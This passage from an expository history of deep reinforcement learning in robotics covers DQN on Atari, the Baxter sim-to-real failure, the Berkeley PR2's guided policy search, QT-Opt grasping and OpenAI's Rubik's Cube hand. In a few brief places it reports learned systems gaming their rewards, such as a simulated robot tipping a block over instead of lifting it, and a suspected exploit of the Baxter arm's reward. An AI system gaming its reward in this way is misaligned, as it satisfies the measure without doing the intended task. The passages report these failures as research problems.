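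By 2020, a later system had outscored the human baseline in all 57 games of an extended set. *Learning to Play* attributes this result to a controller that adapts the learning to each game. But *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argued that such systems were far from superhuman, because many human world records still stood.

### Games with distant rewards

In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores an underground maze, the tester scored 4,367 points and DQN scored zero. In Private Eye, DQN reached 2.5% of the tester's level. Both games give their first rewards only after a long series of correct moves, and DQN explores by occasionally pressing random buttons. With 18 possible actions, a particular series of ten would come up by chance about once in 3.6 trillion tries. Many different series may lead to the same reward, so the real odds are better, but still poor.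 Until DQN receives a reward, its training targets give it nothing to learn from.

Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, got around this by starting the program from positions that a human player had reached. Some rewards were then close enough to find by chance, and scores improved substantially. The method requires an environment that can be set immediately to any chosen state, which is easy with an emulator but rarely possible with a robot.

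Seaquest was hard even though its rewards come early. The player commands a submarine and scores by shooting, but also has to surface for air. Mnih and colleagues thought that Seaquest, Q\*bert and Space Invaders were difficult because they require strategies over long periods. With twenty times as much training and the other changes, DQN reached 78% of the tester's level at Q\*bert, but only 26% at Seaquest.

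### Evolving a driver

Methods other than DQN could also get from images to actions. A few months before the first DQN paper, Koutnik, Cuccu and colleagues (2013), in *Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to drive a car in the racing simulator TORCS using video from the driver's point of view. Programs in earlier TORCS competitions had instead received a small set of features designed for the task.

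The group used evolution, which needs no value function. A program creates many variants of a network, lets each one drive, and builds the next generation from those that scored best. Kohl and Stone's search for a faster walk was similar, but it varied only 12 settings, while the driving network had over a million weights, too many to vary one by one. The group therefore searched over a much smaller set of coefficients that described the pattern of the weights, much as image compression describes a picture by a limited number of waves.

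Evolution uses only the total score from each drive, so it doesn't need to work out which actions earned that score, but it gets less information from each drive than Q-learning, which can learn from every frame. Other researchers had already applied evolution to Atari games, and one of their networks scored 1,720 in Space Invaders, compared with 1,075 in DQN's best game. Mnih and colleagues objected that such networks relied on finding one fixed sequence of moves that worked, and would probably fail if anything disturbed that sequence.

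### What a robot lacks

DQN interested roboticists because the same network design had learned dozens of different games from pixels, which a robot's camera also produces.

The 200 million frames used for each game amount to about 38 days of continuous play at the console's normal speed. An emulator can run many times faster and never wears out. A robot arm would have to run nonstop for more than five weeks, and its early random movements could damage the arm or its surroundings. Assael, Wahlström and colleagues (2015), in *Data-Efficient Learning of Feedback Policies from Image Pixels using Deep Dynamical Models*, described learning from images with little data as a key challenge for autonomous systems. Levine and colleagues addressed this challenge in their PR2 work with guided policy search, which the next section explains.

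An emulator also pauses while the network calculates its next move, whereas a physical process continues. John Carmack, the programmer behind the game *Doom*, called such simulations "turn-based" in a talk published as Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025). In the talk, he also described a robot that plays the games in real time by moving a physical joystick while a camera films the screen. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) presented such a robot, the Robotroller, as part of a system for studying RL in the physical world.

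DQN is also hard to apply to robots because it calculates a separate value for every possible action. That works for a joystick with 18 options, but a robot arm with seven joints has 2,187 combinations even if each joint can only move forwards, move backwards or stay still, and real motors accept any value in a continuous range. Robots also have no built-in score, so somebody has to write the reward.

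### The Baxter arm

In *Towards Vision-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Motion Control*, Zhang, Leitner and colleagues (2015) trained DQN in simulation to avoid the burden of real trials, then connected it to a Baxter, a two-armed research robot. They reduced the task to something like an Atari game. The arm moved in a vertical plane using three joints and had to bring its tip to within 16 centimetres of a blue target. At each step, the network chose one of nine actions, which turned one joint by a small fixed angle or held it still. The simulator drew a simple picture of the arm and the target on a white background.

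Each version of the network took up to 160 hours to train. The version that Zhang and colleagues later tried on the robot had trained on images with random noise, and after three million steps it reached the target in 49.5% of simulated rounds. For the real test, they placed a camera beside the arm and a white sheet behind it, and cropped the images to resemble the simulator's. The success rate was zero no matter how they adjusted the camera.

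To find the cause, the researchers kept the real arm but replaced the camera images with simulated ones drawn from the arm's measured joint angles. The success rate returned to its level in simulation. This showed that the motors and joints were not the cause and that the network had failed because real images differed from simulated ones. It was not a success for learning from vision, though, since the network never used a view of the real arm. The review *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2017) describes "marginal success" on the real arm, which is generous because the system never reached the target using its camera.

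There were already signs of the problem in simulation. The same network succeeded in only 8% of rounds when the simulator also varied the arm's starting pose and shifted the image. A network trained with those variations succeeded in 19.5% under the same conditions. Zhang and colleagues suggested adding more such variation to the simulator, an approach later known as domain randomization, or continuing the training on the real robot. They did not report using the camera to test the networks trained with more variation.

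The reward was a problem even in simulation. The network received 1 for every move that brought the tip closer to the target and −1 for every move that took it further away, however far it moved. An arm could therefore gain a point by retreating in one large movement and returning in two small ones. Zhang and colleagues did not show that this happened, but they suspected that the reward was why success rates fell with further training. The network they tried on the robot had succeeded in 58% of rounds after one million steps, but in only 13.5% by the end of training.

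The same group returned to the task in *Modular Deep Q Networks for Sim-to-real Transfer of Visuo-motor Policies* (2016) and this time got the skill to work on the real arm. They split the network into a part that interprets the image and a part that chooses the movement. The first part passes five numbers to the second: the angles of the three joints and the two coordinates of the target. These numbers resemble the slot car's compressed image, except that the engineers decided in advance what each one should mean.

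## The Berkeley PR2 robot: from camera pixels to motor torques

Zhang and colleagues' Baxter arm never reached its target using a real camera. In the same year, 2015, Sergey Levine, Chelsea Finn, Trevor Darrell and Pieter Abbeel at Berkeley trained a physical PR2 robot to hang up coat hangers and screw caps onto bottles using camera images. Abbeel had earlier worked on the Stanford helicopter.

Their policy controls the seven joints of one arm. Twenty times a second, it takes in a camera image along with the arm's joint angles, position and speed, and outputs a torque (a turning force) for each joint. Its network has about 92,000 adjustable weights. According to Levine and colleagues, methods that search for a policy purely by trial and error tend to work poorly with more than 100 weights, so training the whole network that way would have taken far too much robot time.

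Guided policy search splits the problem in two. Reinforcement learning (RL) first finds a simple controller for each of a few known situations, which takes few trials. The network then uses ordinary supervised learning to imitate all of these controllers. This resembles behaviour cloning, except that the demonstrations come from controllers that learned by trial and error, not from a person.

### From simulated physics to a real arm

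The earliest versions ran only in simulation. Random exploration rarely finds a successful movement in a complex task, so *Variational Policy Search via Trajectory Optimization* (Levine and Koltun, 2013) used trajectory optimisation, which calculates a sequence of actions from a model of the physics, to find good movements for the policy to learn from. *Exploring Deep and Recurrent Architectures for Optimal Control* (Levine, 2013) trained deep networks in this way to turn joint angles into torques for a locomotion task. *Learning Complex Neural Network Policies with Trajectory Optimization* (Levine and Koltun, 2014) later added a constraint that brings the policy and the calculated movements into agreement.

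All of these methods required a model of the physics in advance. Friction and contact are hard to model, which is a problem for a robot pressing a peg against the edge of a hole. Later in 2014, *Learning Neural Network Policies with Guided Policy Search under Unknown Dynamics* (Levine and Abbeel) removed the requirement by estimating the physics from trials, though still in simulation. The first experiments on the PR2 followed in January 2015 and did not use a camera. In *Learning Contact-Rich Manipulation Skills with Guided Policy Search*, Levine, Wagener and Abbeel (2015) had the robot stack Lego blocks, put rings on pegs and attach the wheels of a toy airplane.

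### A controller for each starting position

Suppose the robot has to screw a cap onto a bottle that may stand in any of nine places. The method first learns a separate controller for each place. The controllers minimise a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed:

ℓ = w₁d² + w₂ log(d² + α) + w₃|u|²

Here d is the distance between chosen points on the gripper and their target positions, u stands for the torques, α is a small constant, and the three weights w set the balance between the terms. With squared distance alone, an arm that starts 10 centimetres away and stops 1 centimetre short has already removed 99% of the distance cost, although the cap isn't on the bottle. The logarithm improves precision because it falls steeply near the target, so the last few millimetres still affect the cost noticeably.

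The first controller just holds the arm near its starting pose, with some random noise added. Each trial lasts five seconds, or 100 time steps. After a few trials, the program fits a simple model of how the arm responds:

x_{t+1} ≈ A_t x_t + B_t u_t + c_t

The state x contains the joint angles, the positions of the relevant points and their speeds. A single linear formula like this would describe the whole movement very badly, so the program fits a new one for every time step. Each formula has to be accurate only near what the arm did at that moment. The helicopter's corrected model was likewise accurate only along one path.

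With 32 numbers in the state and seven torques, each number the models predict has 40 unknown coefficients, so fitting them by plain regression would take at least 40 trials. The physics usually changes little in a twentieth of a second, so the program bases a starting estimate on data from other time steps, as well as from previous rounds. Levine and Abbeel found that this reduced the number of trials by a factor of four to eight.

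From the fitted models, the program calculates a better controller of the form

u_t = K_t x_t + k_t + noise

The term k_t supplies a planned torque, and K_t corrects it if the arm is off course. The calculation starts at the last time step and works backwards, using a value function to represent the cost of the remaining steps. Because the models are unreliable far from the recorded trials, the program limits how much each update can change the arm's movements. The robot then runs the new controller, and the program fits the models again.

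In the January experiments, these controllers needed only 20 to 25 trials per task. Learning took about ten minutes, including three to four minutes of movement. The controllers could handle small errors in the target's position. When the researchers moved the lower Lego block by 1 centimetre without giving the controller its new position, the controller succeeded in all five attempts, while a conventional straight-line path failed in all five. With the block 3 centimetres away, a controller that had trained on an unmoved block succeeded in only two of five.

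### Training one network to copy them all

A controller for one bottle position is of little use when the bottle stands 10 centimetres away, and it needs the bottle's position as input. The network is meant to work without being given that position. The robot records camera images during each trial, and the network learns to output the controller's torques from only the image and the arm's own readings. Training gives more weight to errors at moments when a wrong torque would do more harm, such as when the cap meets the bottle.

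Copying lets errors build up, as Ross and Bagnell showed. The DAgger remedy requires running the partly trained policy, which could be dangerous on a strong robot arm. Guided policy search instead adjusts the controllers to suit the network. In its simplest form, the problem is

minimise E_p[ Σ ℓ ] subject to p(u|x) = π(u|x)

where p is a controller, π is the network's policy and E_p averages over the controller's trials. The program doesn't enforce the constraint at once. It alternates between improving the controllers, which pay a penalty for differing from the network, and training the network to match them. At time steps where the two disagree more than average, it doubles the weight of the penalty. By the end, the controllers and the network should behave alike and reach the same situations. Only the controllers ever run on the robot during training.

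The penalty also discourages incompatible solutions. If one controller approached the bottle from the left and the controller for a neighbouring position approached from the right, a network that could barely distinguish the two images might steer between the two approaches.

### What the robot knew during training

The controllers received the target object's position, but the network had to infer it from images. In most tasks the robot held the object in its left gripper while the right arm practised, so the program could calculate the object's position from the left arm's joint angles. The left arm could also move the object to each training position and reset the scene without human help. In the coat hanger task, a person moved the rack between known positions.

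With this arrangement, the network might have learned to rely on the left arm instead of the bottle, so the group covered the arm with cloth. A similar problem had already appeared in the January experiments, in which a small network received the target's position as numbers. On the ring task, it learned to recognise which of the four training positions the arm was in instead of using the exact position of the peg. Moving the peg slightly during each trial fixed this.

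The group also trained the vision layers in advance. The robot moved the object around at random and recorded about 1,000 images with the object's position in each, and the layers learned to predict the position from the image. The first layer's initial weights came from a network that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

The press release *Robot masters new skills through trial and error* (2015) described the robot as completing its tasks "without pre-programmed details". That is fair for the movements, which nobody programmed. But people specified where each object should end up, and the bottle task had an extra cost term that encouraged the wrist to turn at a set speed.

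### From an image to 32 points

The network passes a colour image of 240 by 240 pixels through three convolutional layers, which detect learned patterns anywhere in the image. The layers output 32 maps of 109 by 109 values. Each map has high values where its pattern, such as a corner of the shape-sorting cube, appears in the image.

Networks for recognising objects often discard exact positions at this stage, since a cat is a cat anywhere in the picture. A robot needs the positions. The Berkeley network therefore converts each map into a single point, with an operation called a spatial softmax. It turns the values a into weights that add up to 1, and then takes the weighted average of the pixel coordinates:

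s_ij = e^{a_ij} / Σ e^{a}

point = Σ s_ij × (position of pixel ij)

If column 50 has a weight of 0.8 and columns 49 and 51 have 0.1 each, the average horizontal position is 50. The exponential suppresses weak matches, which helps the network ignore clutter. But the design relies on each pattern appearing exactly once. If two equally good matches appear at columns 20 and 80, the average is also 50, where there may be nothing.

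The 64 coordinates of the 32 points, together with the arm's own readings, pass through two layers of 40 units each, and a final layer outputs the seven torques. On the PR2, software actually sets motor voltages, which are roughly proportional to torque. The slot-car program also compressed its images into a few numbers, but it trained the compression only to rebuild the image. Here the numbers are designed to be image positions, and training on the task determines what they track.

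Levine and colleagues tested how well this design predicted the cube's position. Its average error was 1.30 centimetres, compared with 4.75 centimetres for a version that replaced the softmax and averaging with an ordinary fully connected layer. The design has far fewer weights than that version, which probably helped a lot because there were only about 1,000 images to learn from.

### Four tasks in a few hundred trials

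The group trained a separate network for each of four tasks. The targets varied by 10 to 20 centimetres in each direction, and the robot also held the coat hanger and the hammer at different angles.

| Task | Starting situations in training | Condition for success | Training trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat hanger | 6 | Hanger stays on the rack when released | 156 |
| Shape-sorting cube | 9 | Bottom face of the block is completely inside the cube | 171 |
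| Toy hammer | 15 | Tip of the claw is at least under the nail's centre line | 240 |
| Bottle cap | 9 | Cap doesn't come off when pulled straight up | 288 |

At five seconds per trial, this comes to between 13 and 24 minutes of movement. Levine and colleagues report about 15 minutes. The whole process took three to four hours per task, including computation, resets and image collection for the vision layers. DQN had needed the equivalent of several weeks of play for each game.

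The two results are not directly comparable, because DQN had to learn from only the screen and the score, while the PR2's controllers received the target's position and, at every time step, a cost that measured how close they were to it. Much of the saving in robot time comes from that extra information.

### Did training vision and control together help?

The study's main question was whether to train the whole network on the task or to train the vision separately. In the end-to-end version, the vision layers kept learning during guided policy search. One alternative froze these layers after the position-prediction training but still passed their 32 points to the control layers. The other passed on only the object's predicted position, as in a conventional robot with a separate vision module.

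Each cell in the table gives three success rates, in per cent, for the training positions, new positions, and the training positions with visual distractors such as clothes on the rack or clutter around the bottle. In the hammer task, the new-position test also included new grasps.

| Task | End-to-end | Frozen vision layers | Predicted position only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat hanger | 100 / 100 / 100 | 89 / 88 / 83 | 56 / 58 / 67 |
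| Shape-sorting cube | 96 / 92 / 88 | 70 / 83 / 40 | 0 / 0 / not tested |
| Toy hammer | 91 / 87 / 78 | 62 / 75 / 53 | 9 / 18 / not tested |
| Bottle cap | 89 / 83 / 63 | 56 / 58 / 28 | not reported |

The end-to-end version did best in every test. The fairest comparison is with the version whose vision layers were frozen, because the two networks have the same design and differ only in whether training on the task could change those layers. Across the four tasks combined, end-to-end training raised the success rate from 67% to 93% at the training positions, from 78% to 90% at new positions, and from 47% to 79% with distractors.

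The gain was smallest at new positions, which matter most if the robot is to do more than repeat its training. The bottle task had only 12 trials per version at new positions, too few for ten successes against seven to show a difference on their own. In the cube and hammer tasks, the frozen version did better at new positions than at the training positions. This may be because most of the training positions were at the corners and edges of the range, where the arm has to reach further. Most of the failures on the Lego task in the January experiments were also at the corners.

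In a post by Wright (2015) in *Great Innovative Idea*, the group explains why joint training helps. A vision system trained separately gets no feedback about which of its errors matter, so it has to be accurate all the time. Joint training lets it focus on accuracy at the moments that affect the task. An error of 1 centimetre is harmless while the cap is still high above the bottle, but it ruins the attempt when the two meet. The learned points are consistent with this explanation. On the bottle task, the end-to-end network tracked both sides of the bottle and a point on the cap, while the network trained just to predict position tracked only the bottle's right edge.

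The version that used only the predicted position was a weak baseline, because its estimates were off by about 1 centimetre and some of the tasks allowed errors of just a few millimetres. Levine and colleagues argued that an error of this size was not unusual, since earlier work had found camera-to-hand errors of about 2 centimetres on the PR2. But a factory could buy better cameras, calibrate them carefully and train the vision module on far more than 1,000 images. The experiment shows that joint training made better use of this camera and this amount of data, not that separate vision modules can't work.

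### No human took part

Nobody measured a person doing the study's four tasks, either by hand or by controlling the PR2 remotely. The study compared its method with the straight-line path, with other learning algorithms in simulation, and with the separately trained vision. The PR2's controllers learned from scratch, so there were no human demonstrations to compare them with either. The study therefore doesn't support the headline *Robots match human dexterity and speed* (2015), which appeared on a reprint of the New York Times's May 2015 coverage.

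The data don't allow an indirect comparison of speed either, because every trial lasted five seconds and the researchers recorded whether the robot succeeded, not when. Most adults would surely show more dexterity than the robot, which failed to screw on the cap in two of 12 attempts at new positions and in 15 of 40 with clutter nearby.

The setting was also narrow. The camera stayed in the same place during each experiment, and the policies did poorly when the background changed drastically or when another object touched or partly hid the target. The distractor test used only the training positions, so it is unclear how the robot would have performed with clutter and a new position together. Training on objects that move freely would have required extra equipment such as motion capture, because the controllers require the position of every object.

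The PR2 experiments showed that a deep network could learn precise, contact-heavy movements from images on a physical robot in an afternoon. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2021) rank guided policy search among the first deep RL methods practical for handling objects from images in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Levine and Finn co-wrote that review, so it isn't an outside judgement, but it describes the method's limits openly.

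### What lasted and what researchers replaced

The separate controllers were the part of the method that held up least well over time. Ibarz and colleagues explain that the number of trials generally grows in proportion to the number of starting situations. The cube task used nine positions in an area of 16 by 10 centimetres. At the same spacing, a table one metre square would need about 280 positions, or more than 5,000 trials at 19 trials per position. The robot would also have to return to each position repeatedly, which is easy when its other hand is holding the cube but much harder in an ordinary kitchen.

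*Guided Policy Search via Approximate Mirror Descent* (Montgomery and Levine, 2016) simplified how the method keeps the controllers and the network in agreement. But many researchers moved to model-free RL, which trains the policy or value function directly and doesn't need known starting positions. It can combine experience from different situations, so the number of trials usually grows more slowly than the number of situations. It needs more practice on simple tasks, though. Ibarz and colleagues compare two Lego-stacking experiments, one that took about ten minutes with the local-model approach and another that took a little over two hours with a model-free method. Model-free methods didn't produce good results from raw images on real robots until around 2019. Other projects dealt with the shortage of data by having many robots practise grasping at once.

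Researchers still use teachers that have more information than the policies they train. This is especially convenient in a simulator, where the position of every object is available. However, a teacher with extra information can be impossible to copy. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) gives the example of a player choosing between two doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. Opening the correct door earns 1 point, and listening for the tiger first subtracts 0.1. A teacher who knows where the tiger is opens the correct door at once and never listens. A student who copies the teacher can only guess, and earns 0.5 points on average, while a student who listened first would earn 0.9.

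Their solution comes from guided policy search. After each round of training, the teacher moves back towards what the student can do. Li and colleagues use ordinary RL for the teacher, because the original method relies on a model of the dynamics, which didn't suit their problems. A simulated experiment from 2014 had already given some evidence of the benefit. Levine and Abbeel trained a network to put a peg into a hole without telling it where the hole was, and it learned to slide the peg along the surface until it found the opening. A controller that knew the position and took no account of the network would presumably have put the peg straight in, so the network would have had no search to copy.

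End-to-end training has also lasted, but the PR2 group had already run into a problem with training the whole network from the start. When guided policy search began, the vision layers were partly trained and the control layers were untrained. Training them all at once would have sent large errors back through the network and made the vision layers lose useful features. The group therefore trained the control layers alone first, then the whole network.

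Vision-language-action models face the same problem on a larger scale, because the part that is already trained is a huge network that has learned a great deal about images and language. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) proposes blocking the new action part's errors from reaching that network. The network still learns about actions by predicting them itself, in the same format as its text output. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), attaching an untrained action part without such protection can damage what the network has learned and slow down training.

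## Grasping and the Rubik's Cube: learning on many robots and in simulation

The PR2 needed only a few hundred trials per task because its controllers had the position of every object. A robot that picks unfamiliar things out of a bin lacks this information and needs far more practice. Between 2016 and 2019, Google collected that practice with a group of real robot arms, while OpenAI generated it in a simulator.

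### Seven arms and 580,000 grasps

Google's first large grasping system, from 2016, learned from about 900,000 attempts to predict whether a grasp would work. Its successor, *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018), used RL on seven arms, each with a two-finger gripper and an over-the-shoulder camera pointed into a bin. Over four months, the arms made 580,000 attempts on about 1,000 objects. This took some 800 hours of robot time, or 33 days, close to the 38 days of play that DQN had for each Atari game. Staff swapped the objects every four hours during the working day and left the arms unattended at night.

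The system scored each attempt automatically. After the attempt, the camera photographed the bin, the arm dropped whatever it was holding, and the camera took a second picture. If the two pictures differed, the attempt earned a reward of 1. The test was slightly too strict, since three of the 28 failures it recorded for the best policy were really successes.

QT-Opt's network takes in an image and one proposed action and estimates that action's value, so it doesn't need a fixed list of actions as DQN does. To choose an action, the program rates 64 random proposals, keeps the best six, and then rates 64 more drawn from around those six. Other methods train a second network to propose the best action, but Kalashnikov and colleagues considered them too unstable for experiments on this scale.

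Picking the highest of many estimates tends to cause the overestimation described earlier. QT-Opt therefore calculated its training targets from the lower of two estimates, each made by an older copy of the network. In a test on recorded grasps, this raised the success rate from 63% to 81%.

The arms also needed some successes to learn from, and random movements produced almost none. A simple script therefore made the first attempts by lowering the gripper at a random spot, closing it and lifting, which worked 15–30% of the time. But the script always did much the same thing, so its attempts provided little data on other actions. In simulation, a policy trained only on scripted attempts succeeded 20% of the time, and one trained only on attempts by a half-trained policy reached 37%. A policy trained on an equal mix of the two, with the same total amount of data, reached 86%.

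The group wanted grasps to be quick as well as reliable, and the success rate depended on how they encouraged speed. In one comparison, lowering the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.7 cut the success rate from 53% to 28%. Adding a penalty of 0.05 per time step raised it to 63%.

### Grasps that nobody demonstrated

The final policy succeeded in 96% of 714 attempts to grasp objects it had not seen in training. A version trained only on the stored data succeeded in 87%. The improvement came from another 28,000 attempts with the latest policy, probably because trying the actions it had overrated showed that they were bad.

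The 2016 system scored 78% on the same test, or 67% when the group retrained it on the usable part of the new data. RL may not explain the whole gap, because QT-Opt could also open and close its gripper at any time, and the older system could not. The lead shrank to four percentage points (76% against 72%) when a robot had to empty a bin of 28 objects in 30 attempts. The last few objects were small and tended to be stuck in corners that the arm couldn't reach.

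QT-Opt also behaved differently from the older system. It pushed blocks apart before picking one up, knocked over a ketchup bottle to get a better grip, and let go and tried again when an object began to slip. These movements earn no reward themselves, but each leads to a situation with a higher value. When the researchers pushed a tennis ball out of the gripper in mid-grasp, QT-Opt picked it up in 28 of 38 attempts, compared with 4 of 25 for the older system.

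Kalashnikov and colleagues did not compare the arms with a person. An adult emptying a bin of toys by hand would rarely fail, so a 96% success rate is strong for a robot with one camera but does not show that it grasps better than people.

### Training a hand in a thousand slightly wrong worlds

OpenAI worked with the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a commercial robot hand with five fingers, 24 degrees of freedom and tendons that move the joints. The hand had to turn a block on its palm to a requested orientation, then to another, up to 50 times in a row. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained the policy entirely in simulation, without human demonstrations.

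No simulator reproduces rubbery fingertips and stretching tendons exactly. A policy trained in a single simulation can come to depend on its errors, such as a little more friction than the real fingers have. Domain randomization trains the policy in many different simulations, so that it can't depend on the errors of any one of them. OpenAI did it in four steps:

1. Engineers measured the real hand and adjusted the simulator to match it as well as they could.
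2. At the start of each attempt, the program drew new physical values. Masses ranged from half to one and a half times the standard value, friction varied by up to 30% and the size of the block by up to 5%. Joint damping, motor strength and gravity changed too.
3. During the attempt, the program added sensor noise, delays, small random pushes and moments when the tracking system lost a finger.
4. A separate network learned to locate the block in camera images. For this network, the program varied the lighting, textures and camera positions.

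The policy isn't given the friction or the mass, but both stay the same throughout an attempt, so it can infer them from how the block responds if it has memory. After five seconds of handling, the network's memory correctly indicated in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average. On the real hand, policies with memory made a median of 13 turns in a row, compared with three or four for those without it.

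Without any randomization, the median on the real hand was zero. Leaving out only the varied physics reduced it from 13 to 2. But randomization made training longer. Learning the task in one fixed simulation took about three years of simulated experience, while reaching the same level with everything varied took about 100 years, or 50 hours on OpenAI's computers.

Even with full randomization, the hand did much worse in reality than in simulation. Its median in simulation was 50 turns, the maximum, while its ten real trials ranged from 1 turn to 50. Andrychowicz and colleagues had designed the randomization for a block. The median fell to 5 with an eight-sided prism, and the hand never got beyond a few turns with a ball.

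### Widening the ranges automatically

People had to choose the ranges in this first version. If the ranges are too narrow, the policy fails on the real hand, and if they are too wide, it may never learn the task. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) automated the choice in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*.

Training starts with a single simulation, in which nothing varies. Later, for example, the program might be varying the width of the cube between 5.5 and 5.9 centimetres. In some attempts it sets the width to exactly 5.9 and draws all the other values from their current ranges. If the policy does well enough on average in these attempts, the program raises the upper limit by a fixed step, and if the policy does badly, it lowers the limit. The program tests the lower limit, and both limits of every other value, in the same way. By the end of training, the cube's width ranged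 from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres, and gravity from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (the real value is 9.8).

The cleanest test compared two policies on the old block task, each trained for about two weeks, one with automatic ranges and the other with the hand-set ranges from 2018. On the real hand, the policy with automatic ranges averaged 13.3 turns in a row and the other averaged 2.7. OpenAI had modified both the hand and the simulator since 2018, and the earlier result had depended heavily on the original setup. The original policy, also trained with the hand-set ranges, averaged 18.8 turns when it was new but 4.0 when Akkaya and colleagues ran it again on the updated equipment.

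Randomizing the images mattered as much as randomizing the physics. A network trained without randomized images misjudged the cube's orientation by about 4 degrees in simulation but by 129 degrees in real images, a failure much like that of the network on the Baxter arm. Training with randomized images reduced the error in real images to about 8 degrees.

### What the hand solved

Kociemba's algorithm, a conventional program, calculated which faces of the Rubik's Cube to turn. The learned policy only carried out the plan, one step at a time, by either flipping the whole cube to bring another face to the top or turning the top face by 90 degrees. It learned to do this from about 13,000 years of simulated experience, collected over several months.

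Akkaya and colleagues gave the hand a solved cube and had it carry out a scramble, which is as hard as undoing one. They used a single random scramble, generated by the rules of speedcubing competitions, that took 43 steps (26 quarter turns and 17 flips). They tested each version ten times.

| Version | Sensing of the cube's faces | Average steps completed | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
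| Hand-set ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, many months | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Same policy | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The 60% success rate that OpenAI publicised is for half of a competition scramble, or about 15 quarter turns. The 20% for the full scramble is two successes in ten trials, which is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. Only the two versions that trained for two weeks differ solely in how their ranges were set, and neither completed half the scramble. Much of the final performance therefore came from months of further training on more computers.

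The best results also relied on a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angle of each face by Bluetooth. Irpan (2019), who had worked on QT-Opt, complained that OpenAI's blog post did not make this clear. He also pointed out that the result still depended heavily on an accurate simulator, since better models of the hand's tendons and pulleys had raised the number of face rotations from 4.8 to 14.3. He argued that randomizing friction can't make up for a force that the simulator leaves out.

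The public argument was mostly about the word "solve". The psychologist Gary Marcus called OpenAI's post misleading, and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, described the attacks as "bad faith criticism", according to The Next Web. OpenAI named the solver, Kociemba's algorithm, in the post but, as Irpan noted, not in the accompanying video. He thought the solver hardly mattered for robotics, because it didn't make the cube any easier to handle. That seems right, but it also means the result is evidence of dexterity and not of puzzle-solving.

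### The hand and human hands

OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) describes one-handed solving as challenging even for humans, and notes that children need several years to develop the dexterity for it. The project did not measure human performance, but the robot would have been slower than practised human solvers, who finish one-handed in well under a minute and choose the moves themselves. In simulation, the policy needed about four seconds per flip, so the 17 flips in the full scramble would take more than a minute, not counting the time to turn the faces.

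The robot also had help that people don't. A motion-capture system tracked its fingertips in three dimensions, and in the best runs sensors inside the cube measured the cube's state. But the policy received no touch signals, because the engineers could not simulate the fingertip sensors realistically.

The hand did cope with some conditions that training had not included. It could still complete several moves while wearing a rubber glove, with some of its fingers tied together, or while someone prodded the cube with a toy giraffe. The policy also adapted during use. In simulation, its first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, and when the researchers disabled a joint partway through, its failures jumped and then gradually declined.

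### Irpan's case against deep RL

In February 2018, a few months before the QT-Opt paper appeared, Irpan (2018) explained in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* why he usually told people that RL could not solve their problem. He worked in the field and expected RL to succeed eventually, but he complained that published successes hid how often the methods failed.

Deep RL needed too much data. Rainbow, DQN's successor, took about 83 hours of play to reach the human baseline on a typical Atari game, while most people pick up such a game in minutes. Even simple simulated robots that didn't have to interpret camera images needed 100,000 to 10 million time steps.

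Other methods often did better than deep RL. A search algorithm that could try out moves in the Atari emulator easily outscored DQN, and planning with a model of the physics produced good simulated walking without any training. Irpan granted that these comparisons were unfair, since DQN had no access to a model, but said that a person who only wants a working system won't care. Many people assumed that Boston Dynamics' robots used RL, but they used classical control at the time.

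Training was also unstable. Irpan ran the same program ten times on a very easy task, balancing a pendulum, and changed only the random numbers. Three runs failed. He wrote that such a failure rate "counts as working" in deep RL, though in supervised learning he would have taken it as proof of a bug.

Finally, rewards were hard to get right. In another group's simulation, a robot was supposed to lift a block, and its reward depended on the height of the block's bottom face. It learned to tip the block over instead. Rewarding only complete success avoids such tricks, but the reward often comes too rarely for the robot to learn anything.

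Two years later, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that researchers had since tackled most of these problems. The grasping and Rubik's Cube projects only partly support this claim.

Both projects dealt with the need for so much data mainly by producing more of it. QT-Opt did use data more efficiently than the 2016 system, matching its 78% with about a third as many grasps. But 320,000 grasps is still a lot of practice, and 13,000 simulated years is far more. Simulation made experience easier to get, but it required more computing and engineers to build the simulator.

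There is less evidence on training stability. Andrychowicz and colleagues reported almost no instability, but they showed only one run of each experiment. The QT-Opt group reused data from one experiment in the next, so its real-robot results aren't independent repeats. OpenAI kept changing the simulator, network and settings during the months it spent training the cube policy, so that run would be very hard to reproduce.

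QT-Opt clearly beat an earlier learning system, but Kalashnikov and colleagues did not compare it with the best engineered grasping systems of the time, many of which used depth cameras. Andrychowicz and colleagues said their hand could do things that existing methods without learning could not. They did not test such a method on the hand, but the claim is plausible because planning finger movements usually requires exact models of the hand and the object. To solve the puzzle itself, which has an exact model, OpenAI used a conventional algorithm, as Irpan would have advised.

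QT-Opt made the most progress in simplifying rewards. Apart from the small time penalty, it learned from success or failure alone, although it needed the script to get started. The OpenAI hand still had a more detailed reward, with points in proportion to how far the object rotated towards the target, 5 more for reaching it and a penalty of 20 for dropping the object.

### AlphaNIST: assembly from success or failure

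In October 2026, *AlphaNIST* (Zhang, Akinola and colleagues, 2026) extended the simple reward to all 20 tasks of a standard assembly board from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), training one policy on them in simulation. The tasks include inserting pegs and electrical connectors, meshing gears and threading nuts, with parts as small as 4 millimetres. The policy earns 1 point when a part is within a millimetre of its final position, and loses a small amount for large or forceful movements. It learned without demonstrations or any reward for moving a part closer to that position.

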